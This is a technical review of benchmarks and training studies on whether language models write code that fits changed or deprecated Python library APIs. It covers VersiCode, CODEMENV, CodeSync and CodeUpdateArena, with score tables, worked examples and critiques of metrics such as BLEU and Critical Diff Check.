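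Ashik and colleagues tested this with 270 changes to Python libraries, nearly all released after the models' training data ended. They asked 11 models to write a short example using each changed API. The prompt contained a brief description of the change, either alone or with the API's full documentation. GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer made at least some use of the change, and its judgments matched those of human judges 91.4% of the time. The team then ran the answers that passed this check with the library version that introduced the change.

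With the description alone, 74.6% of answers used the change, and 42.6% of those ran. With the documentation, 92.9% used the change, and 66.4% of those ran. The share of all answers that both used the change and ran rose from about 34% to 58%. Asking the models to reason and then check their own code against the documentation raised the share that ran from 66.4% to about 74%, but hardly affected how many used the change.

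Documentation therefore usually overrides memory, at least in the choice of API. In one exception, GPT-4o mini was prompted to use `np.unique_values`, which NumPy 2.0 added, but it called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. The older function still works, so this didn't break the code.

Modified APIs were the hardest, probably because their names stay the same while the details change. Even with documentation, only 58.2% of the answers that used the modification ran. For GPT-4o mini, adding the documentation lowered this share from 94 of 121 answers to 87 of 124.

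Not all the failed runs came from models reproducing old APIs they had memorized. When Ashik and colleagues sorted the failures that remained under their best prompt, 47.9% were unrelated to the change, and many of these were syntax errors. About a third of the 270 changes were new APIs, which had no old version to memorize. The models, GPT-4o mini and ten open models with at most 34 billion parameters, were also weak by current standards, and all were trained on data from 2023 or earlier.

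Newer agents can have the opposite problem and rely too heavily on the prompt. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. Only about 4% of the agents' choices matched the code. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share to 91%. The agents could read both conflicting sources, which differs from a conflict between an agent's prompt and its memory, but outdated documentation could mislead an agent in the same way.

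### Does memory matter if an agent can look things up?

In LibEvoBench's main tests, the models had no tools and couldn't reason before answering. Cipollone and colleagues defend this by arguing that agents also choose most API calls without deliberating. If so, a search tool helps only when the model is uncertain, so it wouldn't help a model that is confident about an outdated API.

In LibEvoBench, Sonnet 4.6 had a web-search tool and time to reason on 16,444 PyTorch prompts at level 2, but it never searched. Its instructions were to output only the replacement code, which may have discouraged it from using the tool.

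Studies of agents doing longer tasks are more convincing. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna write programs using installed libraries whose source code and documentation it could read. With a minimal prompt, it never opened the library in 24% of attempts. All of these attempts involved well-known libraries, and it never opened pandas in 76% of the attempts that used it. When agents did search, most of their search terms looked like function or class names, and few shared a word with the task. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that agents "verify the API they remember". This suggests that memory matters even when an agent looks things up, because it affects what the agent searches for.

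An agent can also search for the wrong thing. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a project pinned to old versions of Django. The agent assumed a newer pattern applied, searched for evidence about that pattern, and changed the code to match it without checking which version was installed.

The main objection to the argument is that agents can run their code. A call to a removed function fails as soon as it runs, and the agent can fix it without first recognizing that its memory might be wrong. Misra and colleagues found that search agents usually did better on GitChameleon 2.0 when they could run code. So for renamed and removed functions, a poor memory may lead to little more than a failed run.

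Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real coding sessions containing 2,034 failures. After a failure, the agent first read code in 31% of cases, retried the same action in 20% and read documentation in 5%. Gao and Chen counted only documentation in the project or fetched by the agent with a dedicated tool, so they would have missed pages read in a browser.

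Running code doesn't expose every outdated call, however, since deprecated functions and silent changes raise no error. In a code migration test in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, one customized model passed 80.5% of tasks when deprecated calls were allowed and 50.0% when they weren't. An agent that only checked whether its code worked would have accepted every solution counted in the 80.5%. LibEvoBench's scores are therefore most relevant to agents when an outdated call causes no error, and probably exaggerate the problem when it does.

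How often agents look things up also depends on how people set them up. When Orlanski and colleagues required GPT-5.6 Luna to use the library as much as possible and suggested reading the documentation first, the share of attempts that never opened the documentation fell from 24% to zero. *YUL* (2026) introduces a tool that checks each library version an agent declares, blocks outdated ones and reports the latest release, without relying on the model's judgement. Of the 42 runs in which Anthropic's Opus had declared an old version, 39 ended on the latest one. Like ReplaceAPI, though, the tool would be a poor fit for a project pinned to an old release.

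## VersiCode and CODEMENV: rewriting a snippet for another library version

Code updating tasks show the model a working call from another library version, whereas completion tasks hide the call. VersiCode and CODEMENV use short snippets, so the model doesn't have to search through a whole repository for the affected code.

*VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 11,268 records for its completion and updating tasks. The records cover 300 Python libraries and 2,207 versions released from 2015 to 2023. Each has a library version, a code snippet and a description, written by ChatGPT, of what the snippet does. The snippets come from usage examples in the libraries, code published with research papers, and Stack Overflow.

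### One record as two tasks

This record is for version 1.3.1 of PyTorch, which Python's installer calls `torch`:

```text
Library version: torch==1.3.1
Description: This code prints the callback result for "foo"
with a parameter of 1.

def bar():
    cb = createResolutionCallback(1)
    print(cb("foo"))
```

For completion, the designers hide part of the code. At token level they hide only the function name:

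```text
def bar():
    cb = ________(1)
    print(cb("foo"))
```

VersiCode hides the whole second line in the line-level task and the whole snippet in the block-level task. Block-level "completion" is really instruction-based generation, because the model gets only a library version and a description.

For updating, the model gets the full record and a new version number, `torch==1.4.0`. Wu and colleagues pair two records that have the same library and description but different versions, and use the second record's code as the reference answer:

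```text
def bar():
    cb = createResolutionCallbackFromFrame(1)
    print(cb("foo"))
```

They can also swap the two records to test a downgrade. VersiCode has 38,037 updating tasks in each direction.

The old snippet contains about 88% of the characters in this answer, including the argument and the variable names. It also shows exactly what the code should do, which the description barely explains. The model only has to change the function name, but the snippet doesn't contain the new one. The model may also copy the outdated call, a risk that the block-level task doesn't have.

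An unchanged copy would therefore do well on any measure of overall similarity. It might be correct for some pairs, because the two snippets in a pair must be for different versions but don't have to differ in code. The paper doesn't report a score for copying the input. Such a score would have shown how much of each model's score came from the old snippet.

### Longer gaps, lower scores

VersiCode's original results are for models from May 2024 or earlier. On 2,000 token-level tasks, GPT-4o named the right function 70.4% of the time, Llama 3 70B 47.6% and GPT-3.5 37.6%. GPT-4o scored 87.2% on code from Stack Overflow but 58.4% on examples from the libraries, possibly because many of the Stack Overflow answers were in its training data.

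To compare the three levels, Wu and colleagues turned 119 records into functions with tests, then hid a token, a line or a block in each function. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed the tests when the prompt included the import lines and the version. It also shows scores on Critical Diff Check (CDC), which they designed to judge code without running it.

| Model | Token: tests | Line: tests | Line: CDC | Block: tests | Block: CDC |
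|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 51.8 | 41.0 | 22.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.3 | 36.3 | 29.3 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.7 | 30.7 | 27.6 | 14.9 | 26.6 |

The functions are the same at every level, so the drop in scores comes from how much code the model has to write. Knowledge of the API explains little of the drop from token to line, since GPT-4o used the expected function in 76% of its token-level answers and 79% of its line-level answers. At line level, it also had to get the arguments right. At block level, it used the expected function in only 59% of its answers. Some of the others may have solved the task another way, but at least one of the tests checks that the code calls a particular function, so a solution without that function would fail.

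Removing the version number from the prompt made almost no difference, as in LibEvoBench. GPT-4o's scores changed from 71.2%, 51.8% and 22.6% to 71.0%, 51.1% and 24.8%. Removing the import lines lowered the scores to 52.8%, 35.7% and 7.3%. Imports show which parts of a library the code uses and can contain the answer. In one published example, the code imports `release_memory` by name, and the missing block has to call it.

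### What Critical Diff Check misses

CDC has five rules. The answer must contain the expected API name, have valid syntax, and pass the same number of arguments to that API as the reference does. If the reference uses a `with` statement or named arguments, the answer must use them too.

These rules catch many errors that a general similarity score would miss, but they can still get the result wrong. Suppose the reference for `add_row` is `pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([row])], ignore_index=True)`, and consider two answers:

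- `pd.concat([pd.DataFrame([row]), df], ignore_index=True)` puts the new row at the top of the table instead of the bottom, but satisfies every rule.
- `pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([row])]).reset_index(drop=True)` returns the right table, but fails because `concat` has one argument fewer and no `ignore_index`.

In the table above, GPT-4o's CDC is 11 points lower than its test score at line level and nine points higher at block level. Wu and colleagues call CDC a strong proxy for running the code because the two measures rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.96 at block level. (Their text says 0.9995, which is the token-level figure in their table.) CDC is therefore reasonable for comparing models or prompts, but not for estimating how many answers work. VersiCode's updating tasks have no test scores, only CDC and text similarity.

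Even the reference answers can be doubtful if they haven't been run. An illustration at the start of the VersiCode paper treats `s.backfill()`, which fills gaps in a pandas column, as wrong for pandas 1.4.0. The call still works in that version, and CODEMENV dates the change to pandas 2.0.

### Major and minor versions

Wu and colleagues also report scores for updating code across four kinds of version change. They call a version such as 2.0.0 "major" and one such as 2.1.3 "minor". *KCoEvo* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later tested other models on VersiCode tasks with the same categories. The table gives CDC scores from both studies, in percent.

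| Version change | GPT-4o (Wu) | GPT-3.5 (Wu) | DeepSeek-V3 (Kang) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Kang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major to major | 22.8 | 4.3 | 59.5 | 66.7 |
| Major to minor | 34.1 | 9.0 | 32.8 | 35.4 |
| Minor to major | 39.8 | 18.0 | 9.3 | 24.1 |
| Minor to minor | 32.2 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 28.0 |

Changes between major versions were the hardest for five of the seven models in the first study, but the easiest for every model in the second. The five include GPT-4o, although the first paper's text says that GPT-4o excels at these changes. The selection of tasks probably affects difficulty more than the kind of version change does.

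The categories don't measure how far apart the two versions are. Moving from 1.9.1 to 2.0.0 counts as minor to major, and so does going back from 2.1.3 to 1.0.0. A better test would group tasks by the number of releases between the two versions, or by what changed in the API.

GPT-5, the newest model that Kang and colleagues tested, scored 92.1% on changes between major versions. Its other scores seem to be in the wrong columns. For example, it is listed at 82.8% for minor to major, where the other models' percentages imply 108 tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 82.8%, but 164 of the 198 major-to-minor tasks does. Even so, given the 92.1%, the scores from 2024 are probably a poor guide to how current models perform.

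Kang and colleagues also gave the models a path linking the old API to its replacement in a graph of API changes. On changes from minor to major versions, this raised DeepSeek-V3's CDC score from 9.3% to 75.0%, and the share of its answers with the expected API from 15.7% to 95.4%. The gain isn't surprising, since the path contains much of the answer, but it suggests that the model's main problem was finding the replacement. Even with the path, about a fifth of its answers had the expected API but failed another CDC rule.

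### Does the old code help?

VersiCode could answer this question directly by having a model write a snippet for PyTorch 1.4.0 from its description, then write the same snippet with the 1.3.1 code in the prompt. Any difference in the score would come from the old code. Instead, Wu and colleagues compared block-level and updating tasks that used separate samples and differently worded prompts.

VersiCode concludes that seeing the old code helps weaker models and hinders the two strongest. On a measure of how well the names in the answer match the reference, GPT-3.5 scored 40.8% on block-level completion and 46.0% on upgrading code, while GPT-4o fell from 64.7% to 55.5% and Llama 3 70B from 58.1% to 33.4%.

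The advantage for small models looks much larger when answers with invalid syntax score zero. Under that rule, DeepSeek-Coder 7B scored 0% at block level and 45.4% when upgrading. Without the syntax check, its block-level score was 40.0%, so it was evidently writing something close to the right code. Its block-level answers may have been incomplete or in the wrong format, problems that the old snippet helped it avoid when upgrading.

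The CDC scores don't show clearly whether the old code helps GPT-4o. The model scored 31.7% on block-level tasks with imports. On updating tasks, it scored 22.8% to 39.8% in the four version categories, but only 16.5% for upgrades and 13.1% for downgrades. Every updating task is either an upgrade or a downgrade, so these figures must come from different sets of tasks. Whether the old code appears to help or hurt depends on which set is used.

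*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), which has the same lead author as *VersiCode*, provides a better comparison of writing and updating. Its 335 writing tasks and 334 updating tasks both come from BigCodeBench and are scored by running tests. All seven models did better at updating. DeepSeek-V3 solved 23.9% of the writing tasks and 66.2% of the updating tasks, GPT-4.1-mini 27.8% and 53.3%, and Llama 3 70B 18.5% and 57.2%. This is good evidence that having working code for another version helps, at least compared with writing a whole program from a description. It also casts doubt on VersiCode's finding that old code hinders stronger models.

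Existing code may help partly because the model can leave old calls alone. The study has another 82 writing tasks and 82 updating tasks where a deprecated API still works. Llama 3.1 8B passed 25 of the writing tasks, seven of them with a deprecated API, and 53 of the updating tasks, 18 of them with a deprecated API. The share of passing answers that used a deprecated API was only slightly higher for updating (34%) than for writing (28%).

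The two tasks also appeared to rank models differently. Across five models, scores on HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests) had a correlation of 0.93 with writing scores but only 0.10 with updating scores. The low figure depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which did unusually badly at updating. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.59.

### CODEMENV: finding, explaining and rewriting

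*CODEMENV* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides updating into three parts. The model has to find the functions that won't work in the target version, state what changed, and rewrite the code. The benchmark has 922 items from 19 Python and Java packages. GPT-4 wrote the snippets and three test inputs for each Python item. A rewrite passes if it gives the same outputs as the original code.

One item asks for an update from NumPy 1.26 to 2.0. Its code, shortened and with simpler names, is:

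```python
import numpy as np

def largest_column_total(tables):
    stacked = np.row_stack(tables)
    return stacked.sum(axis=0).max()
```

The function stacks several tables vertically and returns the largest column total. NumPy's developers deprecated `row_stack` in version 2.0 in favour of `vstack`, which does the same thing. A model should identify `row_stack`, describe the change and replace it with `vstack`.

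One prompt covers all three parts and tells the model that the code contains incompatible functions, so the model doesn't have to detect that there is a problem. The table gives average scores, calculated from the published results, for the six general-purpose models that attempted every part. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Part | Python, one incompatible function | Python, two or three | Java |
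|---|---|---|---|
| Find the functions | 76.3 | 26.4 | 79.5 |
| State what changed | 24.1 | 10.0 | 67.7 |
| Rewrite for a newer version | 33.1 | 16.5 | – |
| Rewrite for an older version | 27.5 | 13.6 | – |

Models fail most often at stating what changed. They have to give the kind of change, roughly when it happened and any replacement, and they get no credit for this step if they named the wrong function. Even when the models found the function in a Python item with one incompatibility, they explained the change correctly only about a third of the time.

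A model can fix the code without knowing all of this. GPT-4o rewrote 36% of these Python items correctly but correctly explained the change in only 22%, so it must have fixed some items without explaining the change correctly. For example, knowing that `vstack` does the same job as `row_stack` is more useful than knowing which release deprecated `row_stack`.

GPT-3.5 was the best at finding incompatible functions in Python, scoring 85.1% on snippets with one such function, but one of the worst at rewriting the code. The rewritten code's most common fault was still calling an incompatible function. Some models missed the function, while others identified it correctly and then used it anyway. Finding affected code and replacing it are therefore partly separate skills, and in short snippets the bigger obstacle is knowing what to write instead.

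The Java scores for explaining changes are much higher, probably because the items are repetitive. More than half concern Nashorn, a JavaScript engine that Java's developers deprecated as a whole, so a model that knows this can answer many of them.

#### Problems with the harder items

The larger number of functions in the harder items only partly explains the drop from 76.3% to 26.4% for finding them. A model with an independent 76.3% chance of finding each function would find all of them in about 52% of the harder items. The prompt may also contribute to the drop, since its instructions refer to "the incompatible function" and its sample answer includes only one.

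Some reference answers are also wrong. A harder item that moves code from pandas 2.0 to 1.0.0 lists `bfill` as incompatible, but the snippet's `df.bfill()` call works in both versions. A model that correctly ignored it would lose the mark. The reference answer for the NumPy item wrongly describes `row_stack` as removed and recommends the "stack function". `row_stack` still works in NumPy 2.0, with a warning, so unchanged code would pass the tests. Replacing it with `np.stack` can change the result. For the tables `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` and `[[5, 6], [7, 8]]`, the original function returns 20, but the version with `np.stack` returns 12.

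The tests would catch that mistake, but only in the rewritten code. A language model grades the other two parts by comparing them with the reference answers, and its instructions are looser than the paper's scoring rules. Under the rules, an answer must name exactly the right functions, while the instructions accept any answer that includes them, even if it also names others. The rewriting scores are therefore more reliable than the other two.

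### Upgrading compared with downgrading

When a Python snippet had one incompatible function, all nine models that CODEMENV tested on rewriting did better at adapting it to a newer library version than to an older one. GPT-4o solved 43.8% of the upgrades and 31.6% of the downgrades. CODEMENV attributes this gap to models knowing newer functions better.

However, upgrades start from functions that were removed or replaced, while downgrades start from functions that were added or replaced. An added function may have no equivalent in the older version. For example, `math.prod`, which multiplies a list of numbers, was added in Python 3.8, so code for earlier versions has to multiply them another way. This can make a downgrade harder even for a model that knows both versions perfectly. Of the 212 Python changes behind the benchmark, 79 were additions, 35 were removals and 98 were replacements.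 Only the replacements are used for tasks in both directions, and Cheng and colleagues don't score them separately.

VersiCode's results show no clear pattern between upgrades and downgrades. GPT-4o's CDC score was 16.5% for upgrades and 13.1% for downgrades, and GPT-3.5's was 18.6% and 16.2%, but Llama 3 70B did better at downgrades, scoring 17.6% compared with 11.2% for upgrades. The paper describes a sample of 2,000 updating tasks, but the published percentages fit only 131 tasks in each direction, with six attempts at each. With so few tasks, a score near 15% could have a standard error of about three points, so the gaps for the two GPT models could easily be chance.

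A newer study found the same preference for recent APIs in a different task. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) asked models to write code for three versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. GPT-5.4, run through OpenAI's Codex CLI, solved 82.0% of the tasks for version 2.0 but only 25.3% for version 1.3, where it often used newer ways of writing the code. Older targets weren't always harder, since it solved 67.3% for version 0.43, the oldest of the three.

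## CodeSync: the same API change as completion, correction and multiple choice

VersiCode's writing and updating tasks used separate samples, which made it hard to isolate the effect of showing the model old code. *CODESYNC* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the two Wang teams above) came closer by testing the same API change in three formats. It covers 220 APIs in pandas, NumPy, SciPy, TensorFlow, PyTorch and the web framework Flask.

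CodeSync compared an older and a newer version of each library to find functions, classes and methods that kept their name but changed their parameters. Matching by name misses renamed functions. The comparison found about 6,000 changes, seven in ten of them in PyTorch, and CodeSync kept the APIs for which it could find 15 real calls on GitHub. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote each call as a pair of versions, one for the old signature and one for the new. Ten of the 15 pairs for each API are for training and five are for testing, which gives 1,100 test pairs. Each test pair supplies one completion task, one correction task and one multiple-choice question.

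### One call in three prompts

The function `flask.json.dumps` turns data into text in the JSON format. It used to accept an argument called `app`, which Flask 2.3 removed. The prompts below follow CodeSync's formats, with an invented function. In completion, the code stops at the function's name:

```text
Complete the parameter list of flask.json.dumps.

def stock_as_json(app, stock):
    with app.app_context():
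        return flask.json.dumps
```

In correction, the model gets the outdated call:

```text
The call to flask.json.dumps contains an error. Correct it.

def stock_as_json(app, stock):
    with app.app_context():
        return flask.json.dumps(stock, indent=2, sort_keys=True, app=app)
```

In multiple choice, the code stops at the name again, followed by four options:

```text
Choose the best parameter list for flask.json.dumps.

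A. (stock, indent=2, sort_keys=True, app=app)
B. (stock, indent=2, sort_keys=True)
C. (stock, indent=2, sort_keys=True, app=None)
D. (stock, indent=2, sort_order=True)
```

The reference answer in all three formats is `(stock, indent=2, sort_keys=True)`, which is option B in the multiple-choice version. In every multiple-choice question, one wrong option is the outdated call. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the other two wrong options, with instructions to make them ones that a model that has learned only the old signature would be likely to choose.

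CodeSync's published examples don't name a library version, so the model has to assume the newest one is wanted. Wang and colleagues describe correction as debugging after Python raises an exception, but the prompt doesn't include the exception. In Flask 3.0, the call above fails with a message about an unexpected argument `app`, and a model could fix it by deleting that argument without knowing anything about Flask. Without the message, the model has to work out which argument is outdated. Correction is therefore closer to code updating than to repair from real error messages, which the next section covers.

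### How the ranking changes

The table shows scores for the nine models that the team tested without extra training, all released by early 2025. The last column is the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in one attempt; guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Completion, BLEU | Correction, BLEU | Correction, ROUGE-L | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.93 | 37.07 | 67.13 | 38.98 |
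| GPT-4o-mini | 7.45 | 33.69 | 51.06 | 29.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.29 | 37.91 | 65.85 | 36.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.62 | 32.75 | 61.93 | 34.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.24 | 51.57 | 62.64 | 31.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.32 | 51.81 | 62.76 | 31.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.46 | 30.82 | 49.60 | 37.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.97 | 40.31 | 55.58 | 35.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.06 | 45.03 | 57.92 | 33.49 |

GPT-4o is best at multiple choice but sixth in BLEU on completion and correction, while DeepSeek-V3 is near the top on those two tasks and next to last at multiple choice. The order of the Qwen models reverses completely between correction and multiple choice. The 72B model beats the 14B model by 14 points on correction but trails it by almost four on multiple choice. With 1,100 questions, each multiple-choice score has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, so the multiple-choice gap between these two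 models could be due to chance.

The scores in the table give a rank correlation of 0.63 between completion and correction, and −0.43 between correction and multiple choice. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric, so it is not strong evidence that the format determines which model scores best. When correction is scored with ROUGE-L instead of BLEU, GPT-4o moves from sixth to first, and the correlation with multiple choice rises from −0.43 to 0.23. With only nine models, none of these correlations is reliably different from zero.

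CodeSync's version of ROUGE-L measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so it doesn't penalize extra text, while BLEU does. GPT-4o may therefore be writing the right parameters along with something else. DeepSeek-V3 also has an advantage on any text-similarity score because it wrote the reference answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, has almost identical scores, so the two models' results are barely separate evidence.

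Random guessing would get at least one of five attempts right on about 76% of the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o did so on only 46%, because it mostly repeated the same answer, and that answer was wrong more often than not. The wrong options may explain why larger models don't do better here, since a model that has learned the old signature well is more likely to choose them. The published scores don't show how often models chose the outdated call, so they don't test this explanation directly.

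### How much an unchanged call scores

All nine models score 15 to 32 BLEU points higher on correction than on completion. The correction prompt already contains most of the answer, as in VersiCode's updating tasks, so the higher scores don't show that correction is easier.

Suppose that a model changes nothing in the Flask example and returns `(stock, indent=2, sort_keys=True, app=app)`. If every name, number and punctuation mark counts as a word, this list has 15 words and the reference has 11. The reference also contains 11 of the 15 single words, 9 of the 14 pairs, 8 of the 13 runs of three and 7 of the 12 runs of four. The copied call is longer than the reference, so BLEU applies no penalty for length, and the score is

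(11/15 × 9/14 × 8/13 × 7/12)^(1/4) ≈ 0.64,

or 64 on the scale in the table. That is higher than any model's average, for a call that crashes. ROUGE-L is 100%, because the whole reference appears in the copied call in the right order.

In the completion task, a model could write `(stock)`. This call works in Flask 3.0, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the text should be indented or the keys sorted. The answer still scores zero on BLEU without smoothing, because it shares no run of three words with the reference. A low completion score can therefore result from missing the programmer's formatting options, which the correction prompt includes.

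An unchanged copy doesn't always score so well. In one of CodeSync's published correction examples, where the call is shorter, it would get about 32. Neither CodeSync nor VersiCode reports what copying would score across all its tasks.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have measured how well returning the input unchanged scores. In *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023), copying the faulty program scored 90.80 BLEU, compared with 88.67 for one of the trained models, although copying never produced a correct program. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), which asked models to revise code after a reviewer's comment, copying scored 58.75 and the best model 82.61. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) recommends this baseline for BLEU, but none of the papers it surveyed on the task included it.

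### Outdated calls that still work

Some of CodeSync's "outdated" calls still work. In one published example, the PyTorch method `load_state_dict` gained an optional argument, `assign`, which is false by default. The updated call is `(state_dict, strict=True, assign=False)` and the outdated one is `(state_dict, strict=True)`. Both do the same thing in the new version. If this pair were used in a correction task, the model would be asked to fix an error that doesn't exist. If it were used in a multiple-choice question, there would be two right answers.

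The instructions for writing wrong options make this more likely, because one suggested method is to remove optional parameters from the correct call, and the resulting call will often still run. Running the options against the new library version would have caught these cases, but CodeSync scores its tasks only by text similarity or by the chosen letter. The number of questions with this fault is unknown.

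### Training on the updates

Wang and colleagues also trained five small open models on the 2,200 training pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model the prompt and the updated call. Three other methods, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, also show it the outdated call, as an answer to avoid. For one pair, the quantity that DPO minimizes is

−log σ(β × [log(p(new) / p₀(new)) − log(p(old) / p₀(old))]),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a call, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The constant β, 0.1 here, sets how strongly the method responds to the difference. The quantity falls as the new call becomes more likely relative to the old one. SimPO leaves out the original model and uses the average log probability per token, so that a call's length matters less.

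In the table, "after" gives the lowest and highest scores across DPO, ORPO and SimPO. Completion and correction scores are in BLEU, and multiple-choice scores are in percent.

| Model | Completion: before | after | Correction: before | after | Multiple choice: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0 | 24.5–24.9 | 32.2 | 41.0–46.2 | 28.5 | 32.9–33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.9 | 21.5–23.9 | 11.6 | 54.6–56.9 | 32.6 | 35.4–37.9 |
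| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 21.6–26.8 | 17.7 | 23.0–27.2 | 29.1 | 31.5–36.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 8.4 | 24.4–27.8 | 18.1 | 36.1–40.6 | 10.9 | 18.1–25.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 6.0 | 25.1–28.4 | 30.1 | 41.5–43.8 | 31.3 | 6.4–7.0 |

The training examples were all completion tasks, and completion improved most consistently. All five models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 19.29. But the test calls involve the same 220 APIs as the training calls, and DeepSeek-V3 generated both sets, so part of the gain could come from learning DeepSeek-V3's style.

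The gains were smaller on multiple choice, where style doesn't affect the score. DeepSeek-Coder fell far below chance because, after training, it often failed to answer in the required form. CodeLlama started below chance, probably for a similar reason. Ordinary fine-tuning gave CodeLlama the highest completion score of all, 31.6, but lowered its multiple-choice score from 10.9% to 9.1%.

Qwen2.5-Coder's jump on correction is doubtful. For all three methods, its edit distances on correction match those on completion to two decimal places, which suggests a copying mistake in the published table. The pass@k figures also contain errors, since two models score lower with more attempts, which is impossible.

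Teaching a model to avoid a deprecated API doesn't by itself teach it the replacement. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* tested this on StarCoder2 3B, using prompts from the training set. Training only against deprecated APIs cut the share of answers that used them from 57.4% to 11.7%, but the share that used neither the deprecated API nor its replacement rose from 35.4% to 69.7%. When the training also rewarded the replacement, the model used it in 51.6% of answers, compared with 18.6% without that reward.

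### CodeUpdateArena: changes that never happened

CodeSync uses real API changes, which newer models will have seen in training. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using changes that GPT-4 invented. It has 161 changes to 54 functions in seven Python packages, and 670 programming tasks that require the changed functions.

In one invented change, Python's `math.pow`, which raises a number to a power, gains an argument called `inverse` that makes it return 1 divided by the usual result. A task then asks for the present value of a future payment, given an interest rate and a number of periods. The problem doesn't mention the new argument, so the model has to recognize that it is useful here:

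```python
def present_value(r, n):
    return math.pow(1 + r, n, inverse=True)
```

A model could also write `1 / math.pow(1 + r, n)`, which gives the right value without using the change. Liu and colleagues therefore run each answer with both the old and new versions of the function. It must pass every test with the new version and fail at least one with the old. They call the resulting score UPass. Without any information about the changes, GPT-4 passed the ordinary tests 54.1% of the time, but its UPass was 2.7%.

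This check had to be corrected because many of the original tests calculated the expected answer by calling the new function. With the old function, the test itself crashed, so any solution seemed to depend on the change. Before the team replaced those calls with fixed values, GPT-4's UPass without documentation was 22.7%.

The table shows UPass for one attempt, in percent. The last two columns give scores on a sample of HumanEval problems before and after training on examples, to show how the training affected the model's other skills.

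| Model | No information | Documentation in prompt | Trained on documentation | Trained on examples | HumanEval: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.7 | 34.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 58.7 | – | – | – | – |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 39.8 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 2.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 27.7 | 49.3 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.5 7B | 3.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 29.4 | 67.1 | 37.3 |

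Training on documentation had almost no effect, although putting the same text in the prompt helped. Training on solved tasks that use the change worked much better, but two of the three models lost about half their HumanEval score. Most of the benefit came from examples of the particular change. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-Coder 1.5, examples of other changes raised UPass from 2.6% to 9.6%, while the usual mix raised it to 34.8%.

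Wang and colleagues object that invented changes may give a biased picture of how models handle real ones. The objection is fair, since Python's developers would have little reason to add `inverse` to `math.pow`. CodeUpdateArena also leaves out deprecations, and in examples like this one the old call keeps working. It therefore tests whether a model can use a new feature more than whether it can stop writing calls that break. But with real changes, a model may already know the answer from its original training data, so a researcher can't tell whether the update method had any effect.

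### Later work on teaching models new APIs

*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) found the same pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. UPass was 15.4% with documentation in the prompt, 17.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 20.4% with a new training method, CoRSA, which searches for weights that later updates are less likely to disturb. CoRSA lowered the HumanEval score from 62.8% to 59.2%, a much smaller loss than the worst ones above.

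Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested whether practice in one format carries over to another. They trained models to update old code from a description of a real change, then tested them on writing new programs in CodeUpdateArena, with the documentation in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered DeepSeek-Coder's pass rate from 59.1% to 53.4% and raised Qwen2.5-Coder's from 67.3% to 69.4%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and learns from their scores, raised the rates to 63.6% and as much as 78.7%. (These are ordinary pass rates, so they aren't comparable with UPass.)

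The reward in that experiment was text similarity to the reference, with a penalty for invalid syntax. As in the Flask example, every answer can earn credit for copying the old code, but the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt, so that credit largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when a benchmark compares correction with completion.

Training may be better at teaching a model to use documentation than at replacing the documentation. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,670 tasks on real APIs that were new or changed since December 2023, keeping only those that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had failed three times without help. They fine-tuned the model on some of the APIs and tested it on others. Without documentation, the fine-tuned model solved at most 2.3% of the tasks. With full documentation, training raised the model's score from 71.3% to as much as 85.3%.

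For the untrained model, usage examples were the most helpful part of the documentation. On their own they gave a score of 67.2%, compared with 43.0% for the name and parameters and 3.2% for a description of how the API works. Adding the signature to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for APIs whose parameters had changed, perhaps because some examples don't use the changed parameter. It made almost no difference for entirely new APIs.

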